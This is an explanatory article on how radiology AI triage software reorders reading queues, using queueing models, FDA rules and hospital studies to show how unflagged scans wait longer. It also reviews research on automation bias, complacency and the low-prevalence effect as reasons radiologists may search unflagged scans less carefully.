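# Radiologists' over-reliance on AI triage software: how missing flags and time pressure can lead to missed findings

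## What does AI triage software do, and what is left to the radiologist?

AI triage software checks medical scans for a specific urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain or a blood clot in the lungs, and brings suspicious scans to a doctor's attention sooner. Hospitals run it on scans waiting for a radiologist, the physician who interprets medical images and writes the report that other doctors act on. US regulators call it computer-aided triage and notification (CADt). According to *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in 2018, for strokes caused by a blocked large brain artery (a large vessel occlusion, or LVO).

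AI triage software changes the order in which radiologists see scans, but radiologists still read every scan. A scan that the software does not flag may still show disease. The radiologist may reach that scan later than they would have without the software, or may search it less carefully because it was not flagged.

### One head scan, from scanner to report

A patient comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, and a doctor orders a CT scan of the head. The images go to the hospital's image archive, called PACS (picture archiving and communication system), and the scan joins the reading queue, the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. Thompson and colleagues at the FDA, who model these queues mathematically, assume that radiologists normally read scans in the order they arrive. A doctor who is worried enough can ask for an immediate reading, and the radiologist then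 puts the current scan aside. Otherwise, the headache patient's scan waits its turn until the radiologist opens it, goes through the images and writes the report.

While a scan waits to be read, the archive sends a copy of the images to the triage software, which runs on a hospital server or in the cloud. The software first checks that it can handle that kind of scan, for instance by using information in the file's header (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*). A neural network then computes whether the scan is suspicious for the target condition. One tool for brain bleeding took 43 seconds on average, according to a summary by Innolitics, a firm that handles device submissions and indexes the FDA's records.

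AI triage software gives a single yes or no for the whole scan. At the hospitals studied in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), which evaluated two Aidoc products, the radiologist sees one result per examination and gets a notification when it is positive. A yes can move the scan up the queue, flag it, or send someone a message. The radiologist then either interrupts the scan they are reading or finishes it first. Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist switches immediately, because makers design many products on that assumption. Mastrianni and colleagues also model the radiologist who finishes first.

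Some products send nothing when they find no abnormality, while others report the negative result explicitly. According to Innolitics' entry for *syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage*, the software outputs either "suspected hemorrhage" or "no suspected hemorrhage". An explicit negative looks much more like a diagnosis than no message does. But a radiologist cannot tell from a missing flag alone whether the program found nothing, does not cover the disease that is present, or failed to process the scan.

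The radiologist still has to read every scan after triage software has sorted the queue. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a radiology department into nine stages. It puts ordering the queue, which is where triage software acts, at stage six and interpreting the images at stage seven. At stage seven the radiologist must still search the whole scan for any abnormality, whether or not the software covers it, and weigh the images against what the patient's doctors have written.

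### Reordering, alerting, marking and checking afterwards

Some triage software reorders the queue. Annalise Enterprise, for example, checks head CTs for acute infarct (brain tissue that has recently died from lack of blood). According to its maker, in the clearance file that the FDA (2026) published in March, the program sends a positive result to the hospital's image and order systems, which then give that scan priority.

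Other products alert a team without reordering the reading queue. NeuroICH, which checks scans for bleeding in the brain, only notifies a specialist and runs separately from the normal reading, according to Innolitics' record K241719. Rapid NCCT Stroke, the older product the FDA compared with Annalise Enterprise, can send alerts to clinicians through the archive, by email or to a mobile device. The alerts include compressed preview images, for information only. The recipient may be a stroke doctor who never looks at the reading queue.

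AI that marks regions is used during the reading and places prompts on the image to show possible disease. *Recent Advances in Medical Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using it. In a second-reader system, the radiologist reads the scan before looking at the AI's results, while in a concurrent-reader system the results are available from the start. Hospitals can also run AI after the radiologist has finished the report, so that someone rechecks the scans where the AI's results differ from the report.

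Evidence about one of the four may not apply to the others, even if they use much the same neural network, because they give the radiologist different information at different moments. Unlike a triage flag, a prompt tells the radiologist where to look. A radiologist who opens a scan from a reordered queue may already know that it has no flag. One who reads first and sees the AI's output later has finished the main search before the output could influence it, although knowing that a check will follow might make anyone a little careless. An experiment in which prompts drew readers' eyes to the wrong part of a mammogram therefore applies to triage only with a further argument that the same thing happens when the AI marks nothing. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) also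 warn that the mode of use can affect how one analyses the performance of readers with AI.

US federal regulations (eCFR) also require different evidence for the two kinds of software. Makers of detection software must show that it improves readers' performance, while makers of triage software must show effective triage, such as a shorter time to review, and test the algorithm on its own. The triage rule doesn't require a study of how accurately radiologists read when they can see the flags. A triage product can therefore reach hospitals with good evidence of its own accuracy but none on how a missing flag affects a radiologist's search.

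The FDA explained some of these distinctions in April 2026, when it refused a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI from review before sale. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that much of what a maker learns in developing AI for one use may not carry over to another, including its understanding of the clinical workflow and its method for establishing the correct diagnosis in the test scans. The petitioner had also treated triage separately. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, only a company with an earlier triage clearance could have skipped review for a new triage product, because the rules for triage differ in important ways.

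### The US device class

US law defines triage software as a separate category of device in 21 CFR 892.2080. Under that definition, the software notifies clinicians that time-sensitive images are available for review, but it does not direct their attention to a specific place in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. It works in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". The FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software gives no information from its image analysis other than triage and notification.

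AI triage software prioritises scans but does not diagnose, and radiologists read the unflagged scans in the normal way. The FDA has had to write to stroke teams to remind them what their software is for. According to the file on Annalise Enterprise, clinicians are not to use its results on their own to make decisions, or to rule anything out, and the FDA clearance includes the caution that the absence of a notification does not mean the absence of an infarct. Its makers say the program never lowers a scan's existing priority, but a patient whose scan keeps the same priority still waits longer when others move ahead.

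These conditions apply to the product and its labelling. The eCFR requires makers to describe situations in which a device may fail, such as when image quality is poor, and to explain its proper use to intended users. It doesn't govern how long a tired radiologist spends on an unflagged scan. The safety of the arrangement depends on the assumption that radiologists will still read scans as they normally would once the software is flagging some of them. There is also disagreement about whether the law should continue to require that normal reading for every unflagged scan.

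The number of triage products has grown quickly. The FDA files them under two codes. As of mid-June 2026, Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software* listed 85 clearances under the main code, and its *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* listed 40 under the other, for a total of 125. The FDA cleared at least one more on 18 June. There are fewer distinct products than clearances, since a maker often needs a new clearance to extend an existing product. Aidoc, for example, holds 30 clearances. Triage products are still a minority of the FDA-cleared AI devices in radiology, which numbered 1,104 as of 2026 according to a presentation at the National Academies.

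Many triage products look for brain emergencies, such as bleeding, blocked arteries, infarcts and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid). The FDA had cleared eight products for pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot blocking a lung artery, by the time of *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025). Others look for collapsed lungs, enlarged aortas, appendicitis, spinal fractures, misplaced breathing tubes and suspicious mammograms. Most products target one disease, as Mastrianni and colleagues note, but some newer ones check for several. For example, an Aidoc product from February 2026 checks CT scans for collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation.

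### A thousand scans

How often the software misses disease depends on prevalence, the share of scans in a set that show the disease, and sensitivity, the share of those scans that the software flags. Specificity is the share of disease-free scans that it correctly leaves unflagged. A false negative is a scan that shows the disease but that the software leaves unflagged or a human reader calls clear.

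Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and that the prevalence is 10%.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Disease absent | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the flags are false alarms, even though the program is right nine times in ten on diseased and healthy scans alike, because there are nine times as many healthy scans. One scan in ten showed the disease before the software ran, compared with one in 82 among the 820 unflagged scans. A radiologist is therefore right to consider an unflagged scan less likely to show the disease, but 10 of the 820 still do.

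The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. At 1% instead of 10%, the same program would raise 9 correct flags and 99 false alarms in 1,000 scans, and would miss one diseased scan among the 892 it left unflagged. Test sets usually have a high prevalence. The maker of NeuroICH tested it on 376 scans, about 36% of which showed bleeding, according to Innolitics. A much larger share of flags will be correct in a set like that than on an ordinary night in a hospital where bleeds are rarer.

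Not every product reaches 90%. For one version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, which checks for blocked brain arteries, Innolitics gives a sensitivity of 81.4% and a specificity of 85.5%, against a target of more than 80% for each. At the table's 10% prevalence, that means about 19 missed blockages and 130 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Because the test was small, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 71.6% to 89%, so there could plausibly be from 11 to 28 misses.

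The table also leaves out diseases that the software doesn't target. For any disease that no program covers, Mastrianni and colleagues' model includes an imaginary program that marks every scan negative, with a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. This gives the same queue order as having no program for that disease. If the headache patient has bleeding on the surface of the brain and the hospital's only program checks for infarcts, the scan will go unflagged however accurate that program is.

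### Late, or missed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Brady and colleagues describe it as favouring the AI's decision while ignoring contrary data or a conflicting human judgement, and they distinguish two resulting types of error. An omission error happens when a person misses something because the system did not flag it, and a commission error happens when a person accepts a wrong result because it came from the system. Each of the 90 false alarms in the table could lead to a commission error, and a radiologist who reports a clot that is not there may cause the patient to receive unnecessary treatment. Each of the 10 false negatives could lead to an omission error, as could any scan showing a disease that the software does not cover.

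These are only opportunities for automation bias, though. Radiologists also miss things without software, so a missed finding on an unflagged scan does not by itself prove automation bias. For example, if radiologists would find nine of those ten diseased scans without AI but find only six with it, the bias accounts for three of the four misses, and they would have missed the other one anyway. To measure the effect, a researcher needs some estimate of what the same readers would have found without the AI, and hospital records rarely contain one.

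A diagnosis can be delayed without any reading error. Suppose the headache patient's scan has no flag and several flagged scans go ahead of it. The radiologist who finally opens it may search it perfectly, find the bleeding and phone the ward at once, but the patient has still lost time. This delay comes from the order of the queue, and it shows up in the time stamps that hospitals keep. A finding can also be missed with no wait at all, if the radiologist opens the scan promptly, searches it quickly because it has no flag, and reports it as normal. This error doesn't show up in the time stamps, so somebody has to compare the report with a second reading or with what later happened to the patient. In its comments on the FDA petition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) similarly warns that radiology AI failures may surface as missed findings or delayed diagnoses, with no visible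 malfunction. The same scan can be both delayed and misread, if it waits behind the flagged cases and then gets a hurried reading.

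## How long does a scan wait when the software does not flag it?

A radiologist reads one scan at a time, so every scan that triage software moves forward makes the scans it overtakes wait longer. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* gives an exact version of this trade-off, Kleinrock's conservation law, which comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The law concerns the sum of the average waits of each class of customer, weighted by the share of the server's time which that class uses. This sum is the same in whatever order the server takes the customers, provided that the server never idles while someone is waiting and that the order doesn't change how long each customer takes to serve.

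A hospital can still gain a lot from reordering scans if most of the patients who move forward are ill and most of those who move back are well. But ill patients also move back, and wait longer, when the software misses their disease or doesn't look for it. How much longer they wait depends mainly on how busy the radiologist is and how many other scans are flagged.

### The FDA model of a reading queue

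Thompson and colleagues model a reading room where scans arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and a radiologist reads them at an average rate of μ per hour. The ratio ρ = λ/μ measures congestion. With one radiologist, ρ is the share of working time spent reading. At ρ = 0.3 the radiologist is free 70% of the time, while at ρ = 1 scans arrive as fast as the radiologist can read them and the queue grows without limit. Reading times also vary at random, with most shorter than the average and a few much longer.

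The software divides the arriving scans into flagged and unflagged ones. Flagged scans arrive at the rate

λ₊ = [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)] × λ

The first product inside the brackets is the share of all scans that are flagged correctly, and the second is the share that are false alarms. For the program in the thousand-scan table, each is 0.09, so the program flags 18% of scans and leaves 82% unflagged.

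Because the radiologist in the model switches to a flagged scan at once, an unflagged scan can be put off repeatedly, even after the radiologist has started reading it. Scans that a doctor has asked to have read immediately still go ahead of both groups, so a missing flag does not delay the headache patient's scan if the doctor calls to request this.

Thompson and colleagues' full model needs heavy matrix calculations because it allows for those emergency requests, a second radiologist and different reading speeds for diseased and healthy scans. With one radiologist, no emergency requests and the same average reading time for every scan, a few short formulas give the average waits.

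### One radiologist, six minutes a scan

Suppose that the radiologist takes 6 minutes a scan on average, so μ = 10 an hour, and that 8 scans arrive each hour. Congestion is then 0.8. Write ρ₊ for λ₊/μ, the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up, which here is 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144. The formulas below come from *The M/M/1 system with priorities*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, after subtracting the reading time itself:

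- Wait without AI = (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ)
- Wait if flagged = (1/μ) × ρ₊/(1 − ρ₊)
- Wait if unflagged = (1/μ) × [1/((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)) − 1]

Without AI, the average wait is 6 × 0.8/0.2 = 24 minutes. Flagged scans wait only for other flagged scans, so their average wait is 6 × 0.144/0.856, or about 1 minute.

An unflagged scan waits 29 minutes on average. Because flagged and unflagged scans take the same average time to read, the reading order doesn't change the average number of scans in the department, which is ρ/(1 − ρ) = 4, including the one being read. Flagged scans account for 0.17 of these, leaving 3.83 unflagged. By Little's law, dividing this number by the arrival rate of 6.56 unflagged scans an hour gives the average time each one spends in the department, which is 35 minutes, including 6 minutes of reading.

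The table adds a quiet shift and a very busy one.

| Scans per hour | Congestion (ρ) | Wait without AI | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Extra wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.6 min | 0.3 min | 3.1 min | 0.5 min |
| 8 | 0.80 | 24 min | 1 min | 29 min | 5 min |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 114 min | 1 min | 139 min | 25 min |

The software shifts waiting time from some patients to others without changing the total. At 8 scans an hour, the 180 flagged scans in every 1,000 are read about 23 minutes sooner and the 820 unflagged scans about 5 minutes later, so the time saved and the time lost are both roughly 4,140 minutes. Nearly all of the lost time falls on people who don't have the disease, but 10 of the 820 do have it, and their scans would have been read sooner in a hospital without the software.

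An increase from 8 to 9.5 scans an hour, less than a fifth, makes the ordinary wait almost five times as long. Scans arrive in clumps, and the radiologist can clear a clump only in spare time, which falls from 20% of the shift to 5%. With this congestion, the time a flag saves rises from 23 minutes to 113, and the extra wait for a case the software misses rises from 5 minutes to 25. Departments that buy triage software because they are overwhelmed therefore see both effects at their largest.

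If the radiologist instead always finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one, then at 8 scans an hour, flagged scans wait 5.6 minutes and unflagged ones wait 28 minutes. Whether the radiologist interrupts the current scan or finishes it therefore affects the wait considerably for flagged patients but hardly at all for unflagged ones.

Thompson and colleagues summarise a product's value as the change in the average wait of all patients with the disease:

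average wait with AI = sensitivity × (wait if flagged) + (1 − sensitivity) × (wait if unflagged)

In the example this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 29, or just under 4 minutes, a saving of 20 minutes on the original 24. This average fairly measures the overall benefit, but it combines the missed patients with the rest, so a product can score very well even if one diseased patient in ten waits longer than before.

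For a product with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity, the researchers calculate a saving of about 36 minutes per diseased patient when one radiologist takes 10 minutes a scan at a congestion of 0.8. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a saving of about an hour for a nearly identical product at the same congestion, which can't be right because the average wait without AI would be only 40 minutes. The saving is smaller with two radiologists and barely changes when half of all scans are emergency requests. There is no saving if the software flags nothing or flags everything, because the queue then stays in its original order.

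Thompson and colleagues estimate the clinical effect of these waits from a 2016 meta-analysis of stroke treatment, in which about 3.9% of patients ended up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they were treated. If that relation is linear, and each minute a scan waits to be read delays treatment by a minute, the 25 extra minutes on the very busy shift would leave about 6 in every 100 stroke patients missed by the software with more disability.

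### The longest waits

The average wait is a poor guide to the longest wait. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) measured both in a simulation of the chest X-ray queue at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. The simulation used the arrival pattern and reporting speeds from 1,408 real examinations, which had waited an average of 80 minutes and a maximum of 1,041 minutes for a report. The researchers had a radiologist label another 600 X-rays to estimate how common each disease was, then simulated about a million X-rays across 11,000 simulated days.

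Their neural network looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) first. An X-ray's place in the queue depended on the most urgent finding the network reported, and X-rays with no reported finding went to the back.

Baltruschat and colleagues ran the network at two settings. One kept false alarms down to 5% for each finding and missed 18% of the pneumothoraces. The other missed only 5% of each finding but raised many more false alarms. They also tried a limit on waiting, which moved any X-ray that reached it to the front of the queue regardless of what the network had found. Finally, they tried an imaginary network that never made a mistake. All times are in minutes from the X-ray to the finished report.

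| | Pneumothorax, mean | Pneumothorax, longest | Fluid around the lung, longest | Normal X-ray, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 932 | 80.2 |
| AI, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 2,144 | 113.9 |
| AI, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 2,120 | 101.8 |
| AI, few false alarms, with waiting limit | 38.5 | 979 | 1,357 | 114.4 |
| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 1,016 | 131.5 |

When set to raise few false alarms, the AI cut the mean wait for a pneumothorax by more than half, but the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. (The paper's abstract pairs the 35.6-minute mean with a longest wait of 1,293 minutes, but that maximum belongs to the more sensitive setting.) The increase came from pneumothoraces the AI had missed and moved towards the back of the queue.

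The longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes at the more sensitive setting, even though the software missed far fewer pneumothoraces. Baltruschat and colleagues don't explain why, but their error rates may account for it. The longest wait depends on a single patient, and even the more sensitive setting leaves many patients unflagged. Among a million X-rays there would be about 38,000 pneumothoraces, and missing 5% of them would leave about 1,900 patients who could have the longest wait.

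Each of those candidates also had more X-rays ahead of it at the sensitive setting, because the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20% for pneumothorax and to as much as 78% for foreign objects, the least urgent of the eight findings. If the eight kinds of error are independent, about 66% of normal X-rays carried no flag at the first setting and only about 1% at the sensitive one. A missed pneumothorax with no flag, or with a flag only for something minor, then had nearly all the department's other X-rays ahead of it.

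The same trade-off occurs in the six-minute example. Suppose the maker raises sensitivity from 90% to 98% and specificity falls to 75% as a result. The program now misses 2 diseased scans in 1,000 instead of 10, but at 9.5 scans an hour each unflagged scan, including those with missed disease, waits about 167 minutes instead of 139.

The waiting limit worked better. It cut the longest pneumothorax time to 979 minutes and added only about 3 minutes to the mean. It also doesn't require anyone to know why a scan has no flag.

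Baltruschat and colleagues write that the limit solves the problem of missed cases, which seems a bit strong. With the limit, the longest time for pneumothorax fell back close to the old 890 minutes, but for fluid around the lung it was still 1,357 minutes, against 932 in order of arrival. A hospital can't simply keep lowering the limit, because eventually most of the queue qualifies for promotion and the flags stop mattering. In the six-minute example without AI, about 11% of scans wait more than an hour when 8 arrive each hour, and about 58% do when 9.5 arrive. A one-hour limit would therefore move up only the minority of scans that wait longest on the calmer shift, but on the busier one it would come close to restoring the order of arrival.

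Networks have improved since 2020, and a current one would presumably miss fewer pneumothoraces, but the last row of the table suggests that better accuracy would not prevent every long wait. Even a network that made no mistakes lengthened the longest wait from 932 to 1,016 minutes for fluid around the lung, and from 902 to 1,301 minutes for a mass in the lung. Those patients waited longer because the radiologists had ranked their disease below others.

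### Diseases that no program looks for

Thompson and colleagues' model includes only one disease, so every unflagged patient is either healthy or a false negative. Real queues contain many diseases, and in 2025 Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to cover several diseases and several programs. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had measured the delay for patients who move back in the queue.

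Their main example is a queue of brain scans that includes three emergency conditions: large vessel occlusion; subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering; and subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain. Subarachnoid haemorrhage typically causes a sudden, severe headache like the headache patient's. The hospital has one program for vessel occlusion and another for subdural haemorrhage, but none for subarachnoid haemorrhage. The programs' sensitivity and specificity are the averages for FDA-cleared stroke and brain-bleed products, all between 91% and 94%. One radiologist reads every scan, taking 30 minutes for each.

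Mastrianni and colleagues show the delay for subarachnoid haemorrhage only on graphs, but putting their inputs into the short formulas gives a good estimate. At a congestion of 0.8, every patient would wait 120 minutes on average without AI. With both programs running, patients with either targeted disease would wait about 100 minutes less. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage would wait about 24 minutes longer if flagged scans interrupt the radiologist, and about 20 minutes longer if they don't. With the vessel occlusion program alone, they would wait only about 7 minutes longer, so most of the delay comes from adding the second program.

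Mastrianni and colleagues also compare two rules for a hospital with more than one program. Under what they call the priority rule, the radiologist reads all flagged scans in order of arrival, before any unflagged ones. Under the hierarchical rule, the hospital ranks the diseases, and the radiologist reads scans flagged for vessel occlusion before those flagged for subdural haemorrhage. With the same inputs and interruptions allowed, the hierarchical rule cuts the wait for a flagged occlusion from about 7 minutes to between 1 and 2, and lengthens the wait for a flagged subdural haemorrhage from about 7 minutes to 9. It makes no difference to a patient with subarachnoid haemorrhage, whose unflagged scan waits behind all the flagged scans under both rules. Clinicians might well consider that patient more urgent than one with a subdural haemorrhage, and they rank the diseases that way in the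 example, but the ranking only applies to scans that a program has flagged.

The subdural program checks every plain head CT, including those that show subarachnoid haemorrhage, and sometimes flags one of them by mistake. As its false-alarm rate rises, more patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage move up the queue, until on average they save time. False alarms from the occlusion program only delay them, because that program checks a different type of scan. In a simpler scenario with only the occlusion program, Mastrianni and colleagues found that the delay for subdural haemorrhage stayed under about 15 minutes at the setting that was best for occlusions, and grew to about 50 minutes as false alarms increased.

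The example is somewhat artificial because the accuracy figures for the subdural program come from products that detect brain bleeding in general, which would probably flag many subarachnoid haemorrhages too. Subarachnoid haemorrhage is best read here as a stand-in for any urgent disease that a hospital's software doesn't cover. The example also deliberately assumes a single radiologist, which gives the largest savings and delays one could expect.

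The FDA now offers software for both calculations. *QuCAD* implements the single-disease model, and the agency recommends it to makers who need to show that their product triages effectively. Its main result is the time saved for patients with the target disease. The multi-disease version, multi-QuCAD, also calculates the delays for other patients. The FDA added it to the *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in May 2026.

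### Predicted and observed savings in Chicago

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, by researchers from the FDA and the University of Chicago, compares the single-disease model with a real department. The researchers wanted to explain why hospitals that had installed triage software for pulmonary embolism reported results ranging from no detectable time saving to a clear saving of 12 minutes. They collected 11,252 CT scans of the lung arteries from 2018 to 2022, before and after the hospital installed an Aidoc program, and compared turnaround times for the scans that showed an embolism.

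During working hours, the mean turnaround time fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. The model had predicted a drop of 29.6 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, the mean fell by 2.8 minutes, from 44.8 to 42.0, which could easily be chance. The model had predicted a drop of 2.1 minutes.

The program was equally accurate in both periods, but it saved 22 minutes during working hours and almost no time outside them, as one would expect from the effect of congestion. A new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them. With three radiologists each taking just over 6 minutes a scan, congestion was about 0.95 during working hours and 0.64 at other times.

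The model's predictions match the observed results convincingly in direction, but the match in exact numbers is less convincing because the observed daytime saving has a confidence interval from 6 to 39 minutes, and many predictions would have fallen inside it. The researchers had no record of how many radiologists were available at any moment, so they assumed three, in a department that usually had three or four. With four, the model would have predicted a daytime saving close to zero. They also had to drop almost a third of the original scans because their recorded completion times were later than their reports. The period with AI began around the end of 2019 and included two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed the flow of scans independently of the software.

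The researchers measured turnaround for all embolism scans together, flagged or not, so the study did not directly test how much longer a scan waits when the program misses an embolism. The model does imply that the extra wait was tiny in this department, because few scans would have moved ahead of an unflagged one. Its radiologists also read X-rays and many other examinations that the program never checked, and by the researchers' inputs only about 1 scan in 200 in the whole queue would have been flagged. The 5 and 25 extra minutes in the six-minute example come from a queue where the program checks every scan and flags 18% of them. A hospital with one narrow program and a large mixed queue is much closer to the Chicago case. It becomes more like the six-minute example if it adds programs or puts the scans that a program checks in a separate queue.

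Nobody has yet tested the multi-disease model against hospital records. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that a test would require knowing every disease in a reading queue, when each scan entered the queue, and when a radiologist opened it.

Both models also rest on the assumption that flags don't affect how long radiologists spend on a scan. The Chicago researchers took their reading times from the period before the hospital installed the program, because they didn't know how the program affected them. In a congested queue, even a small change in reading time can greatly change the wait. Suppose the radiologist in the six-minute example, with 9.5 scans arriving each hour, spends five and a half minutes on each unflagged scan instead of six. By the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' formula for queues with interruptions, the average wait for an unflagged scan falls from 139 minutes to about 53.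 A radiologist with a two-hour backlog therefore has a strong incentive to read unflagged scans a little faster, and the time stamps would show only that waits got shorter.

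## Why might a reader search an unflagged scan less thoroughly?

A backlog gives a radiologist one reason to hurry through unflagged scans. Psychologists have suggested several other reasons why a radiologist might search them less thoroughly, and most would apply on a quiet shift too. These explanations predict different kinds of missed findings, so researchers can partly distinguish them through experiments.

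### Five explanations

People may check a machine less once they are used to it working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant in some sessions and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the system's failures than those working with varying reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the system was.

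If radiologists behave the same way, they should miss more after the software has performed steadily for a long time, and when other work competes for their attention. Experience may not protect them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Parasuraman co-wrote, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking complacency to missing advice and automation bias to incorrect advice. By that distinction, a triage product that doesn't flag a bleed would encourage complacency, and one that wrongly reports "no suspected hemorrhage" would encourage automation bias.

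A radiologist may also hand over part of the work on purpose. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, call this cognitive offloading, the transfer of tasks such as detection or measurement from people to AI. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, people with a heavy workload often consciously decide to rely on automation, even when it is imperfect. Deliberate offloading should be selective, so a radiologist who hands over the search for bleeding would still look for tumours and fractures. They would also take back some of the work if they learned that the software was less accurate than it seemed. Kunar and Watson give some evidence for this last point in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, where they found that people relied less on a detection system when told it was more fallible.

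Marks that software places on an image can draw a reader's attention away from the rest of it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that correct marks help people, while incorrect marks harm their search. This explanation predicts misses outside the marked regions, but it doesn't apply to an unflagged scan with no marks.

Radiologists also sometimes stop looking once they have found something, a habit called satisfaction of search. It should mostly cause misses on flagged scans, for example when a radiologist confirms a flagged bleed and overlooks a fracture. On an unflagged scan, it can happen only if the radiologist finds something else first.

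Finally, a radiologist may anchor on the AI's result, giving too much weight to the first opinion they encounter. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe an imagined radiologist who notices the faintly spiky edges of a breast lesion but dismisses them because the AI gave it a low score. A longer search would not have helped, since the radiologist had already seen the abnormality, but seeing the AI's result later might have. In one of Kunar's experiments, people who searched the mammogram before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks at once, with no increase in false alarms. Either anchoring or the marks drawing people's attention would explain that result.

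Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with text messages beside the image. They showed 152 people without medical training 300 mammogram images, 30 of which contained a cancer. Messages indicated a suspected cancer for 20 of those 30 images and, wrongly, for 90 of the 270 normal ones. About half of the participants saw no message with the remaining images, much like scans without a flag, while the other participants saw an explicit negative such as "Cancer Absent".

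Overall, participants missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones, so over-reliance can occur without a mark on the image. The gap was wider when every image carried a message, which is a reason to worry about triage products that report negative results explicitly. But in one of the four experiments, where the only message was "Cancer Likely", participants missed more of the flagged cancers. Patterson and Kunar also had no group that worked without AI, so they can't separate the harm of a missing flag from the benefit of a correct one.

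### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with or without AI. Triage software could produce this prevalence effect by making disease rarer among the scans it leaves unflagged. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions.

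A common explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a very large shift, of about 1.8 standard deviations, towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. People who shift this way miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

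The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right. Radiologists rarely find out so quickly, so Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory results may overstate the effect in practice. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

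Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each added mammogram was read by a single radiologist, who believed it was a real case. Nine months after the last reading, six of the 14 read all 100 in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

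The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the cancers were visible. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but that difference could be due to chance. A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than prevalence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. That's a fair point, but interruptions or tiredness could still explain some of the difference.

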